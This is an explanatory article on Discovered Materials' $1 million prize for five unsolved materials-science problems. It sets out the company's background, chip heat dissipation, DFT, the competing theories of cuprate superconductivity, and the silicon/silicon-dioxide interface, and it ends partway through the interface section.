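# The Discovered Materials $1 Million Prize for Five Unsolved Problems in Materials Science

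## What is the prize, and who is offering it?

Discovered Materials is offering $200,000 for a solution to each of five open problems in materials science, or $1 million in all. Materials science is the study of how a solid's composition and internal structure determine its properties, for example why one compound conducts electricity and another blocks it, or why two samples of the same ceramic conduct heat differently. The company, a San Francisco startup, looks for new chip materials using AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as code and simulations. It announced the prize in early November 2026. It hopes the entries will show whether AI is getting better at materials science, but it will pay the same amount for a human's solution.

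### The offer

The technology news site TechCrunch reported the prize on 5 November. Schock (2026), in *1 Mio. Dollar für fünf ungelöste Materialprobleme der KI*, summarised that report the same day for a German consumer-technology site. The company wants:

- a theory of superconductivity in the cuprates, layered copper-oxide compounds, many of which carry current without resistance at unusually high temperatures;
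- a numerical method for finding the structure of the boundary between silicon and silicon dioxide, its insulating oxide;
- a method that links a material's grain structure, the arrangement of the small crystals inside it, to its thermal properties, so that engineers can design better heat conductors;
- an explanation of why light changes the behaviour of materials;
- an improvement to density functional theory (DFT), the standard method for computing a material's properties.

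Some of the questions are loosely worded. Light changes materials in many ways, several of them well understood, and an "improvement" to DFT could be anything from a small gain in accuracy to a new theory. Schock says an advisory board of researchers from international universities formulated the questions, and names one member, Felipe da Jornada of Stanford University.

Entry seems to be open to anyone. According to the headline of Business Today's *Scientists couldn’t solve these problems for years* (2026), the company is offering the money to anyone who can solve the problems, and Schock reports that the company cares little whether a professor or an AI lab solves them. The company had already tried frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day, on the five problems, and they made little progress. Hindustan Times' *IIT Madras alumni-founded AI startup offers up to $1 million*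 (2026) describes the sum more exactly as "up to $1 million", since the company owes the full amount only if somebody solves all five.

Most public information about the prize comes from the company itself. Schock, who wrote with the help of AI tools, relied on TechCrunch's report and found independent confirmation of the startup's funding but not of the prize. The two Indian outlets followed with reports on 8 and 9 November, so there is little doubt that the offer exists. Discovered Materials does not appear to have published any rules, however, and Schock notes that TechCrunch gave no deadlines or conditions of entry. There is also no public information on who will judge, what standard a solution has to meet, what happens if two groups solve the same problem, or who would own a winning method. Ownership might matter a good deal to entrants, because a reliable way to design better heat conductors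 could be worth far more than $200,000 to a company that develops chip materials, as Discovered Materials does.

### The company

Discovered Materials is less than a year old. Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley investor that accepts startups in batches, took it into the Spring 2026 batch under an earlier name, Matforge. Y Combinator's *matforge* entry lists a team of two, founders Akash Ramdas and Advaith Sridhar. They met more than a decade ago at IIT Madras, an Indian engineering university, according to Pulse 2.0's *Discovered Materials Raises $9 Million Seed Funding*.

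Ramdas, the materials scientist, earned a doctorate at Stanford, stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher, and has spent about 11 years on semiconductor materials, much of it on interconnects, the microscopic wires that join a chip's transistors. According to the company's Y Combinator entry, Intel and TSMC, two of the largest chipmakers, have put his interconnect materials on their roadmaps. This is the company's own description of his work, and being on a roadmap doesn't mean the materials are used in products. Sridhar's background is in AI, which he studied at Carnegie Mellon University. He was the founding applied scientist at Persona AI, where he built agents for telecom and cryptocurrency companies. According to the company's earlier website, matforge's *AI scientists for material discovery*, his work at Persona AI and at Luma Labs, which bought it, covered post-training and evaluating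 models and the software that lets them act as agents.

The company announced its first large funding round, $9 million in seed money, on 10 August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026). Lightspeed India Partners led the round. Entrepreneur India's *Discovered Materials Raises USD9 Mn Seed Round* (2026) lists the other backers as Y Combinator, the venture firm Peak XV Partners, and individual investors including Paul Graham, Gokul Rajaram and Thariq Shihipar. The money is for hiring, laboratory work and running more agents. The prize is a serious commitment, since paying five winners would take a ninth of the round. The company has not said whether it has set aside the prize money.

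The company's business depends on speeding up materials research. Pulse 2.0 reports that taking a new semiconductor material from research to factory can take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The founders say they can shorten the research stage with agents that combine simulation, synthesis and experiment. The Y Combinator entry promises to turn more than ten years of laboratory work into months, while Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at Lightspeed, speaks of compressing years of research into days. Ramdas also said in August that the company had, within three months, made thermal materials as good as products that the largest chemical companies took years to develop. Pulse 2.0 reports this claim without measurements or product names, so outsiders cannot check it.

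Ramdas and da Jornada, the adviser, have worked together before. In 2023, they and Reed presented a study at an American Physical Society meeting in which they screened more than 12,000 two-element chemical formulas for possible replacements for copper wiring and found over 500 that nobody had considered. Ramdas and da Jornada also co-wrote with others *Surface conduction and reduced electrical resistivity in ultrathin noncrystalline NbP semimetal* (2024), a paper on very thin films of niobium phosphide, in which both acknowledge support from the same US National Science Foundation grant.

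This sort of overlap is common in a specialised field, and joint papers do not establish that da Jornada supervised Ramdas's doctorate. He is also an obvious person to ask, because at least two of the five problems are close to his own work. Stanford University's *Felipe Jornada* page describes research on excited states, which light produces in a material, and on predicting the properties of new materials from quantum mechanics. The company does not seem to have mentioned the connection publicly. It would matter most if the advisers also judged the entries.

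### Why heat limits stacked chips

Discovered Materials' first target is heat in AI chips, and the prize problem about grains is directly relevant to it. *Material Discovery Bench*, the page for a test of AI models that the company released in August, explains that AI chips lose most of their energy moving data between memory and logic, the circuits that do the calculating. Today the two usually sit side by side. Stacking them would greatly shorten the distance data has to travel, and the company estimates that this would cut the energy spent per bit by a factor of 10 to 100.

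Stacking makes cooling harder. A modern graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models, gives off roughly 140 watts per square centimetre, by the company's figure. An electric hotplate on full power gives off less than 10. In an ordinary package, the heat leaves through the back of the chip, which is silicon and conducts heat well, into a heat sink. In a stack, heat from the lower layers has to pass through the layers above and the dielectrics between them, which are electrically insulating materials that separate conductors. The usual dielectric is silicon dioxide, a glass with a thermal conductivity (κ) of about 1.4 watts per metre per kelvin, roughly a hundredth of silicon's.

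The size of the effect is easy to estimate. When heat flows steadily through a flat layer, the temperature difference across it is

ΔT = q × t / κ

where q is the heat passing through each unit of area and t is the thickness. Take a layer of silicon dioxide 10 micrometres thick, about a tenth of the width of a hair, and pass 140 watts per square centimetre through it. The hot side ends up 10 °C warmer than the cool side, which a designer could live with. Now stack four such chips with the heat sink on top and 10 micrometres of oxide between each pair. The lowest oxide layer carries the heat of one chip, the next carries that of two, and the one above it that of three. The differences come to 10, 20 and 30 °C, so the bottom chip runs 60 °C hotter than the top one. Chips generally have to stay below about 100 °C, and the cooling water or air has used up part of that allowance before the stack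 adds anything. Replace the oxide with a dielectric whose κ is 20, and the 60 °C falls to about 4.

Heat is less of a problem in real stacks than in this estimate, because copper passes through the insulation and carries some of the heat, and memory runs cooler than logic. But the estimate shows why a modest-sounding improvement in an insulator could decide whether a design is workable.

Chip designers want the material to have a low dielectric constant, a measure of how strongly it responds to an electric field, as well as a high κ. Two wires with an insulator between them act as a capacitor, a device that stores charge, and the circuit has to charge or discharge it every time a signal changes. The energy this takes rises in proportion to the insulator's dielectric constant. In its benchmark, the company asks for κ above 20, a dielectric constant below 10, and minimum values for stiffness.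 The limit of 10 is generous, since silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of about 3.9. A material that only just qualified would cool the stack much better than silicon dioxide but use more energy at every switch.

Known crystals such as diamond and aluminium nitride already meet both numbers easily, but they are hard to put on a chip. Manufacturers usually grow good diamond films at well over 600 °C, and the wiring of a finished chip starts to degrade at around 400 °C. To be valuable here, a dielectric must have the right properties, and a factory must be able to deposit it as a thin film without damaging the chip underneath.

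### Crystals, electrons and phonons

Diamond conducts heat a thousand times better than glass, though both are electrical insulators, because its atoms are arranged differently. In a crystal like diamond, the atoms sit in a pattern that repeats in every direction. The repeating block is called the unit cell, and several copies treated as one larger block form a supercell. A supercell built from exact copies describes the same material as the unit cell.

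Few solids are a single crystal. Most metals and ceramics are made of many small crystals, called grains, whose repeating patterns of atoms are oriented in different directions. The orientation changes at the grain boundaries, where grains meet. The atoms in glass have no repeating pattern.

Electrons decide whether a solid conducts electricity. In a metal some of them move freely and carry both current and most of the heat. In a dielectric an energy gap holds them back: an electron needs a large push before it can reach a state in which it is free to move, and an ordinary voltage does not supply one. Heat then has to travel by another route, as vibration. Atoms in a solid behave a little like weights joined by springs, so that a disturbance in one place spreads as a wave. Quantum mechanics allows these waves to gain or lose energy only in fixed amounts, and physicists call one such amount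 a phonon. They treat phonons much like particles of a gas, which travel, collide and carry energy from the hot end to the cold end. That picture gives a simple approximate formula:

κ ≈ ⅓ C v ℓ

C is the heat the material stores per unit volume per degree, v is the speed of the phonons, and ℓ is the average distance a phonon travels before something deflects it. Diamond has light atoms and very stiff bonds, so v is high, and in a good crystal ℓ is a few hundred nanometres. In silicon dioxide glass ℓ is less than one nanometre, a few atoms' width, because the atoms form no regular pattern for the wave to follow. Grain boundaries deflect phonons too, so a ceramic with fine grains usually conducts worse than a single crystal of the same compound.

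### What a simulation computes

Researchers can compute much of what they need to judge a hypothetical crystal before anyone makes it. They give a program the elements and their positions in the unit cell. The program calculates how the electrons would arrange themselves around those atoms, and from that the total energy and the force on each atom. It then moves the atoms until the forces vanish, which gives the structure the crystal would settle into.

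Nearly everything else comes from disturbing that structure slightly. Moving an atom a little and measuring how hard the others pull it back gives the stiffness of the "springs", and from that the phonons. If some pattern of small movements lowers the energy, the crystal would distort into a different structure, and researchers call it dynamically unstable. Larger displacements show how phonons collide, which researchers need to know to calculate κ. Applying an electric field gives the dielectric constant.

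The underlying method is usually density functional theory (DFT). It computes a material's properties from its electron density at each point in space, which is far easier than tracking every interaction between electrons. The theory is exact in principle, but physicists have to approximate one part, the exchange-correlation functional, because nobody knows a usable exact form for it.

DFT also gets slower as the number of atoms grows. The US Department of Energy promotes a machine-learning method, MALA, that runs more than 5,000 times faster than DFT on systems of 2,000 atoms and has handled systems of over 100,000. But a cube of silicon one micrometre across contains about 50 billion atoms. This hardly matters for a perfect crystal, because a unit cell of a few atoms can represent the whole. A grain boundary or the edge between a crystal and a glass can't be simplified this way, and two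 of the five prize problems involve such regions.

The company uses simulation to screen the crystals its agents propose. In the benchmark, a model proposes a crystal, tests it with computing tools and submits it. The company then checks the crystal with DFT and recomputes its thermal properties. A crystal that passes may still be impossible to make, so the company also asks for a synthesis recipe, which gives the ingredients, steps and conditions for producing the material in a laboratory. Of the more than 500 materials that models had proposed by August, one came with a recipe that was graded plausible.

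## What would a theory of cuprate superconductivity have to explain?

One of the five prize problems asks for a theory of superconductivity in the cuprates. Physicists agree about much of what happens in these materials. Below a critical temperature (Tc), electrons form pairs, and the pairs carry current without resistance. What makes the electrons pair is still in dispute, 40 years after the discovery. A full theory would have to settle that. It would also have to explain the odd states a cuprate passes through as its composition changes, and why one cuprate superconducts below 38 K and another below 133 K. (Kelvin, K, counts degrees above absolute zero; water freezes at 273 K.)

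### Pairing through phonons

Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, when he cooled mercury to 4.2 K and its electrical resistance vanished. Superconductors also expel magnetic fields. In 1957, John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and John Schrieffer explained superconductivity in mercury and similar metals with what is now called BCS theory.

Electrons repel each other, so something has to overcome the repulsion before they can pair. In BCS theory, the crystal does this. A passing electron pulls the positive ions around it slightly towards its path. The ions are heavy and slow, so the electron is gone by the time they have moved, and the region it leaves behind has a little extra positive charge, which attracts another electron. Because of the delay, the two electrons never have to be close together at the same moment, and their repulsion does little to stop them pairing. In quantum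 terms, they have exchanged a phonon. The pairs then settle into one shared quantum state. Breaking a pair takes a minimum amount of energy, the superconducting gap, and the collisions that cause resistance in an ordinary metal no longer slow the current.

The theory is good enough to estimate Tc. Tran, Dam and colleagues (2024), in *Superconductor Discovery in the Emerging Paradigm of Materials Informatics*, give the formula that most researchers use:

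Tc = (ω / 1.2) × exp[ −1.04 (1 + λ) / (λ − μ* (1 + 0.62 λ)) ]

Here ω is an average phonon frequency, expressed as a temperature, λ is the strength of the coupling between electrons and phonons, and μ* is what remains of the repulsion, usually 0.10 to 0.20. With ω = 300 K and μ* = 0.1, a coupling of 0.5 gives a Tc of about 4 K, a coupling of 1 gives 21 K, and a coupling of 1.5, the largest for which the formula is reliable, gives 34 K. The record for a phonon superconductor at ordinary pressure is not much higher, at 39 K in magnesium diboride.

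Hydrogen atoms are light, so they vibrate much faster than heavier atoms, which raises ω. Theorists predicted in 2017 that a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen, LaH₁₀, would superconduct at a high temperature, and two years later experimenters found a Tc of about 250 K at 1.7 million times atmospheric pressure. So a high Tc does not by itself rule out phonons. The prediction also shows that physicists with a working theory can calculate Tc for a compound that nobody has made.

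### Why the cuprates don't fit

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found superconductivity at about 35 K in an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper. Within a year other researchers had reached 93 K with yttrium in place of lanthanum. *High Temperature Superconductivity in the Cuprates* (Keimer, Kivelson and colleagues, 2014) describes this as far above what most physicists had thought possible.

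The more serious difficulty is that BCS theory starts from a metal whose electrons move almost independently, whereas in cuprates the repulsion between electrons dominates. All cuprates contain flat sheets in which copper and oxygen atoms form a square grid, separated by layers of other elements. In the simplest compound, La₂CuO₄, each copper atom has one unpaired electron. The usual reasoning about electrons in crystals and the most common DFT approximations both predict that such a material is a metal. It is actually an insulator, because two electrons on the same copper atom repel each other so strongly that each electron stays on its own atom.

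The pairs are different too. In mercury the gap is about the same whichever way the electrons move. In a cuprate it is largest for electrons moving along the copper-oxygen bonds and falls to zero along the diagonals of the grid. If kx and ky are the components of an electron's momentum along the two bond directions, in units set by the grid spacing, the gap is roughly

Δ(k) = ½ Δ₀ (cos kx − cos ky)

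The superconducting gap in cuprates is positive along one bond direction and negative along the other, a pattern called d-wave pairing. The two electrons in a d-wave pair are never on the same atom, so they avoid the strongest repulsion. Phonons more naturally produce a gap with the same sign in every direction.

### From insulator to superconductor

Researchers turn the insulator into a superconductor by removing electrons from the copper-oxygen sheets, for example by replacing some of the lanthanum with strontium. Each removed electron leaves a hole, which moves through the sheet like a positive charge. The number of holes per copper atom, p, determines much of a cuprate's behaviour.

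An electron's spin makes it a tiny magnet. With no holes, neighbouring spins point in opposite directions across the whole sheet, an arrangement called antiferromagnetism. In the lanthanum compounds, two holes per 100 copper atoms are enough to destroy this long-range pattern, though neighbouring spins still tend to point in opposite directions at much higher p.

Superconductivity begins at p ≈ 0.05, is strongest at 0.16 and ends at about 0.27, according to Naqib and Islam (2026), in *Pseudogap in hole doped cuprates*. On a graph of Tc against p it forms a dome, and researchers describe the dome with an empirical formula:

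Tc = Tc,max × [1 − 82.6 (p − 0.16)²]

For the yttrium compound, whose maximum is 93 K, the formula gives 65 K at p = 0.10. The formula is a fit to measurements. It doesn't explain the dome, and researchers have to supply the maximum for each compound. That maximum is about 95 K for the mercury cuprate with one copper-oxygen sheet in each repeating unit, and 133 K for the related compound with three sheets. A complete theory would have to explain these differences as well as the dome.

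The pseudogap lies above the left half of the dome. In an ordinary superconductor, the gap opens at Tc. In a cuprate with few holes, part of a gap opens at a much higher temperature, T*, while the material still has resistance. Electrons moving along the bonds lose their low-energy states, while those moving along the diagonals keep theirs. The pseudogap shrinks as p rises and disappears near p = 0.19. The density of mobile charges also changes there. *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors* (Bathinda, 2026) describes measurements in which it drops from 1 + p per copper atom above that point to p below it. Nobody has explained why the density falls by one charge per copper atom.

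Above the top of the dome the cuprate is a "strange metal", whose resistance rises in proportion to temperature. In an ordinary metal at low temperature, collisions between electrons make it rise with the square of temperature instead. With still more holes the ordinary behaviour gradually returns, and physicists write the part of the resistivity that depends on temperature as

ρ = A T + B T²

Louis Taillefer and collaborators found that Tc is proportional to A on the right-hand side of the dome, and that both reach zero at the same p. Whatever scatters the electrons in the strange metal therefore seems to be connected with whatever pairs them, and Bathinda considers this relation the key test for any candidate theory.

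### The Hubbard model

Most theorists start from a drastically simplified cuprate, the Hubbard model. It reduces the sheet to a square grid of sites, one for each copper atom, and leaves out the oxygen, the other layers and the phonons. Its energy has two terms:

H = −t Σ⟨ij⟩,σ (c†iσ cjσ + c†jσ ciσ) + U Σi ni↑ ni↓

The first term describes hopping. The operator cjσ removes an electron with spin σ (up or down) from site j, c†iσ puts one on site i, and the sum covers all pairs of nearest neighbours. The larger t is, the more electrons can lower their energy by spreading out. In the second term, ni↑ and ni↓ are the numbers of up and down electrons on site i. Their product is 1 when the site holds two electrons and 0 otherwise, so each doubly occupied site adds U to the energy.

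This is enough to produce antiferromagnetism. Take two neighbouring sites with one electron each. If the spins are parallel, neither electron can hop, because two electrons with the same spin can't share a site, and the energy is zero. If the spins are opposite and form a combined state of zero total spin, a singlet, either electron can hop onto its neighbour's site and back. The doubly occupied states cost U, and hopping connects them to the singlet with a total strength of 2t. The energy E then satisfies E(E − U) = (2t)², and the lower solution is

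E = ½ [U − √(U² + 16t²)] ≈ −4t²/U when U is much larger than t.

Opposite spins lower the energy by the superexchange energy, J = 4t²/U. With t = 0.4 eV and U = 12t = 4.8 eV, J = 4 × 0.16 / 4.8 ≈ 0.133 eV, close to the exact solution of 0.130 eV. This corresponds to a temperature of about 1,500 K, roughly nine times the highest cuprate Tc, so magnetism is easily strong enough to matter for pairing.

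There is also a simple argument for how antiferromagnetism could help holes pair. A hole on the square grid breaks the antiferromagnetic links to its four neighbours. Two holes far apart break eight links, but two side by side break only seven because they share one, so staying together saves roughly the energy of one link. But holes also lower their energy by moving freely, and staying together restricts that movement. Theorists can't tell from this argument alone which effect is larger.

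### What could hold the pairs together?

Philip Anderson proposed in 1987 that the pairs already exist in the insulator. In this picture, neighbouring spins form singlets, and the sheet is in a resonating valence bond state, a mixture of many ways of dividing the spins into such pairs, much as chemists describe benzene as a mixture of bond arrangements. The singlets can't carry current while every site is full, but they can move once there are holes. Superexchange pairs the electrons directly. In Anderson's words, quoted by Bathinda, J "attracts electrons of opposite spins to be on neighboring sites". Pairing should therefore get stronger when J does, which experimenters can test.

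A different school starts from the metal and keeps more of BCS theory. The antiferromagnetic pattern has gone, but short-lived patches of it come and go, and electrons could exchange these spin fluctuations as they exchange phonons in mercury. The interaction is repulsive, and it can still cause pairing, as the equation for the gap shows:

Δ(k) = −Σk′ Γ(k,k′) Δ(k′) / 2E(k′)

Γ is the interaction between electrons, positive if they repel, and E(k′) is the energy of an electron in the superconductor. If Γ is positive and Δ has the same sign everywhere, the two sides of the equation have opposite signs, so there is no solution. But antiferromagnetic fluctuations make Γ largest between momenta where the d-wave gap has opposite signs. This change of sign cancels the minus sign in the equation, which then has a solution of the shape that experiments find, and this is the account's main success.

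It also faces two objections, both of which Bathinda discusses. Anthony Leggett pointed out that the fluctuations come from the same electrons that pair up. As more electrons pair, fewer should be left to produce the fluctuations, whereas pairing in mercury leaves the ions unchanged. Anderson objected that U and J act far too quickly to resemble the slow, delayed attraction of BCS theory. Neither objection rules it out, especially in models that include the oxygen atoms. But the calculation applies only when U is small compared with the hopping energy, which is not the case in cuprates.

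Some researchers still favor phonons as the mechanism. Electrons in cuprates interact with them, and replacing ordinary oxygen with a heavier isotope, which slows the vibrations, lowers Tc. The change is very small at the top of the dome and larger in compounds with fewer holes. It is hard to explain the d-wave gap and the magnetism with phonons alone, but they might well add to another mechanism and could explain some of the differences between compounds.

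The remaining account concerns competition between states rather than what pairs the electrons. Cuprates can also form stripes, which are rows of holes between antiferromagnetic regions, and other regular patterns of charge. These states have nearly the same energy as the superconducting state, so small changes in composition can determine which one forms. The question is whether the pseudogap is one of these competing states or consists of pairs that form above Tc but lack the phase coherence needed for superconductivity. If it consists of such pairs, T* would merge with Tc at high p, whereas if it is a separate state, the T* line would enter the superconducting dome and end inside it, near p = 0.19. These predictions are hard to test because superconductivity hides the pseudogap in the region where they differ.

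Experiments support both explanations. *Equivalence of pseudogap and pairing energy in a cuprate high-temperature superconductor* (2024) studied the charge carried by a tiny current between a microscope tip and a bismuth cuprate. It found pairs at energies up to that of the pseudogap, which favours early pairing. In October 2026, McRae reported in *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors* evidence that the pseudogap competes with superconductivity and may not foster it. The Simons Foundation's *Quantum Tug-of-War Limits Higher-Temperature Superconductivity* (2026) also describes superconductivity competing with another state. Naqib and Islam, reviewing more than 30 years of work, conclude that the pseudogap is more than a forerunner of superconductivity, but add that the two explanations may be compatible.

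### Does the Hubbard model superconduct?

If the Hubbard model contains the essential physics of the cuprates, it should be a superconductor for realistic values of t, U and p. This is hard to check because every large simulation has to approximate. Each site can be empty or hold one up electron, one down electron, or both, so a grid of 256 sites has 4²⁵⁶ configurations, about 10¹⁵⁴.

Qin, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Absence of superconductivity in the pure two-dimensional Hubbard model*, used two methods with unrelated weaknesses. The density matrix renormalization group is extremely accurate on narrow strips but requires too much computation on wide ones. The other method, a form of quantum Monte Carlo, samples configurations at random and can handle wide grids, but it needs an approximation to keep positive and negative contributions from nearly canceling and leaving mostly noise.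 The researchers compared the methods on strips four and six sites wide, where they agreed closely, and then used Monte Carlo on grids of more than 250 sites. They applied a weak artificial field that encourages pairs, measured the response, and extrapolated it to zero field and an infinite grid. The same procedure had reproduced the known antiferromagnetism of the model without holes.

The Hubbard model did not superconduct with U between about 6t and 8t and p between 0.1 and 0.2, which covers the top of the dome. Electrons paired only over short distances. Qin and colleagues limited their conclusion to this range because other calculations show superconductivity when U is small.

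Many of the same researchers then added one term, which lets electrons hop diagonally to the next-nearest site with strength t′, as they can in real cuprates. *Coexistence of superconductivity with partially filled stripes in the Hubbard model* (Xu, Chung and colleagues, 2023) used U = 8t on grids of up to about 500 sites, with t′ = −0.2t for added holes and +0.2t for added electrons. This time d-wave pairing survived, and it formed a dome both with added holes and with added electrons. The dome was larger for holes, as in real cuprates, and with added holes superconductivity coexisted with stripes.

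The result is delicate. On narrow strips with added electrons, one standard way of joining the edges gave strong pairing and another gave none. This difference was much larger than the final estimate of the pairing, so Xu and colleagues averaged over many ways of joining the edges. *Absence of superconductivity in the two-dimensional Hubbard model* (2021) had used a different approximation and found no superconducting transition at U = 8t, even with hopping to second and third neighbours. But *Superconductivity in the two-dimensional Hubbard model revealed by neural quantum states* (2025), which used a neural network to represent the electrons' quantum state, found superconductivity alongside partly filled stripes at t′ = −0.3t. Three quite different methods now find superconductivity, so that answer looks more likely to be right.

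Even then, a theory of the cuprates would be some way off. Xu and colleagues calculated the strength of pairing at absolute zero, which they expect to be only loosely related to Tc. A simulation can also show that a model superconducts without explaining why, just as an experiment can for a material.

### Measuring pairs atom by atom

The most direct test so far of whether superexchange causes pairing used a microscope. In a real cuprate, electrons move between copper atoms through an oxygen atom, and moving an electron from oxygen to copper takes the charge-transfer energy, ℰ. The superexchange energy is then J ≈ 4t⁴/ℰ³, where t is now the hopping between copper and oxygen. With t ≈ 0.4 eV and ℰ ≈ 1 eV, J is about 0.10 eV, close to the Hubbard value. If superexchange causes pairing, there should be more pairs where ℰ is smaller.

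Comparing different compounds wouldn't settle this, because they differ in too many other ways. In *On the Electron Pairing Mechanism of Copper-Oxide High Temperature Superconductivity*, O'Mahony, Ren and colleagues (2021) made the comparison inside one crystal, a bismuth cuprate with p ≈ 0.17. Its layers don't quite fit together, so the crystal ripples with a wavelength of 26 ångströms (2.6 nanometres). Along each ripple, the distance between a copper atom and the oxygen atom above it varies by up to 12%. The researchers scanned the surface with an ordinary tip to measure ℰ and with a superconducting tip, which picks up a current of electron pairs, to measure the pair density.

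ℰ was about 1.35 eV where the oxygen was closest to the copper and about 0.95 eV where it was farthest away. The pair density fell as ℰ rose, by 0.81 ± 0.17 of its average value for each additional electronvolt. A numerical calculation based on superexchange had predicted a fall of 0.93 ± 0.1 for this material, so theory and experiment agree within their errors.

O'Mahony and colleagues concluded that superexchange is the pairing mechanism in this compound. The evidence is good, but inferring a mechanism from a matching slope is a large step. If t stays constant, the formula gives a J nearly three times as large at 0.95 eV as at 1.35 eV, while the measured slope implies the pair density rises by only about 40%. Pairing evidently isn't just proportional to J, and the case for superexchange depends on the numerical calculation, whose predictions for other cuprates range from about 0.3 to 1.0.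 The case would be stronger if the rival theories had predicted different slopes.

Singh (2022) wrote in *Is the problem of Cuprate high-Tc superconductivity a solved problem?* that the experiment settled the debate in favour of superexchange. Writing in 2026 under the name Bathinda, the same physicist calls the experiment an important step and asks whether the field will accept it as the solution. Bathinda now proposes a "theoretical minimum": a theory must derive the proportionality between Tc and A, and it must explain why superconductivity is most robust near p = 0.19, the point around which the dome shrinks when researchers weaken superconductivity with zinc impurities or a magnetic field. In Bathinda's view, neither superexchange nor the theory of pairing from repulsion meets this minimum yet.

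### A new record, and several claimed solutions

The highest Tc at ordinary pressure rose in 2026 for the first time since 1993, in the same mercury cuprate that held the previous record.

| Year | Material | Tc | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | mercury | 4.2 K | ordinary |
| 1974 | Nb₃Ge | 23.2 K | ordinary |
| 1986 | lanthanum barium copper oxide | about 35 K | ordinary |
| 1987 | YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 93 K | ordinary |
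| 1993 | HgBa₂Ca₂Cu₃O₈₊δ | 133 K | ordinary |
| 1994 | the same compound | 164 K | 31 gigapascals |
| 2026 | the same compound, after a pressure quench | 151 K | ordinary |

In *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) raised Tc above 150 K by squeezing crystals about a tenth of a millimetre across between two diamonds. They then cooled the crystals to 4.2 K and suddenly released the pressure, which preserved part of the increase. The best sample had a Tc of 158 K at 18.9 gigapascals and 151 K after the release. At these temperatures the resistance begins to drop sharply, and it reaches zero at a lower temperature.

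The improved state doesn't last if the crystal gets too warm. One sample's Tc fell from 147 K to 143 K after it warmed to room temperature, and was about 140 K once the crystal was out of the diamond cell. Another sample kept its higher Tc for at least three days at 77 K. The team also saw a drop in resistance at 172 K in one sample, but couldn't reproduce it and doesn't count it as a record. Deng and colleagues attribute the retained Tc to strain or defects, but the details still have to be worked out. They reached the record by trying different pressures and temperatures, without relying on an agreed theory of pairing.

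Researchers regularly publish complete theories of the cuprates. *Ionic-Bond-Driven Atom-Bridged Room-Temperature Cooper Pairing in Cuprates and Nickelates* (2025) claims 32 pieces of experimental evidence in its subtitle. *Chemical Perspectives on Cuprate Superconductivity* (2026) proposes that the pairs are neighbouring spins protected by holes, and derives the size of the pseudogap from J. Engineers Online's *Het mysterie van hoge-temperatuur-supergeleiding ontrafeld* (October 2026) announced that researchers had solved the mystery, but added that they had identified the mechanism in only one family of materials. None of these has won general acceptance. Naqib and Islam wrote in November that the pairing mechanism was still unsettled.

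Theorists may also have to revise what they are trying to explain. *A 40-Year Assumption About High-Temperature Superconductors Just Fell Apart* (Nield, 2026) describes an X-ray study of a lanthanum cuprate by the University of Warwick and the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility. The researchers found that the crystal is a patchwork of two atomic arrangements with unusually wide boundaries between them, whereas nearly all theories assume a uniform structure. They have examined only one compound this way so far, but if other cuprates are similar, some of the differences in Tc between compounds could come from the patchwork rather than the pairing mechanism.

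### Finding superconductors with AI

AI has made more visible progress in finding new superconductors than in explaining known ones. According to thesynthesisai, in *The Lattice*, an international group used machine learning to choose two compounds of ruthenium and boron, one with yttrium and one with lutetium. The yttrium compound superconducts below 0.81 K and the lutetium compound below 0.95 K. Neither is a cuprate, and the discovery contributes nothing to the dispute over J and spin fluctuations.

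Predicting new cuprates has been harder. In a student project described in *AI-Assisted Search for High Temperature Cuprate Superconductors*, May tried to make 26 compounds that an AI model had proposed. May ground the ingredients together, heated the powder to 800 °C and then 900 °C for 12 hours each, and tested for superconductivity with a sensitive magnetometer. None of the samples superconducted. But only five contained a crystal structure missing from the databases, and May suspects that most of the predicted crystals never formed. Some of the recipes called for as many as seven elements, which can easily combine into several simpler compounds instead. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the proposed cuprates would superconduct.

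## Why is the boundary between silicon and its oxide hard to compute?

Another prize problem is to develop a numerical method for finding the structure of the interface between silicon and silicon dioxide. Schock paraphrases the task in one line, without specifying a required accuracy or which properties to reproduce. The structure means the positions of the atoms, and no unit cell can represent all of it because the interface joins a crystal to a glass.

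Physicists have studied the interface for more than 60 years and know its average structure fairly well. But they can't yet predict from the conditions in a furnace where the atoms will end up or how many will be missing a bond.

### What the interface does in a transistor

Transistors are switches. In the usual type, a metal electrode called the gate sits above the silicon with a thin insulator in between. A voltage on the gate draws electrons to the top few nanometres of the silicon, and current flows through this layer, right against the interface. If the interface is rough, it scatters the electrons and reduces the current. A defect there can also trap an electron. In newer chips most of the insulator is another oxide, such as hafnium dioxide, but manufacturers keep a very thin film of silicon dioxide underneath because it forms a much better interface with silicon.

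Trapped electrons cancel part of the gate's effect, so the transistor needs a higher voltage to switch on. The extra voltage is

ΔV = e N / C

where e is the charge of an electron, N is the number of trapped electrons per unit area and C is the capacitance of the insulator per unit area. For 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide, C is about 3.5 microfarads per square centimetre. With 10¹² trapped electrons per square centimetre, ΔV is 46 millivolts, a serious error in a chip that runs on about 0.7 volts. With 10¹⁰, it is half a millivolt.

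Average defect densities also hide differences between transistors. A current-carrying layer 20 by 50 nanometres would have ten defects at the higher density. At the lower density, only about one transistor in ten would have a defect. Jeong, Tavazza and DeCost (2026) point out in *Bridging Atomistic Simulation and Experimental Processing Timescales with Goal-Directed Deep Reinforcement Learning* that single defects matter more as transistors shrink.

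### What experimenters have measured

Manufacturers make the best interfaces by heating silicon in oxygen. In the silicon crystal, each atom has four silicon neighbours. In the oxide, each silicon atom sits at the centre of a tetrahedron of four oxygen atoms, and each oxygen atom links two tetrahedra. The tetrahedra are rigid but join at varying angles, so the oxide has no repeating pattern.

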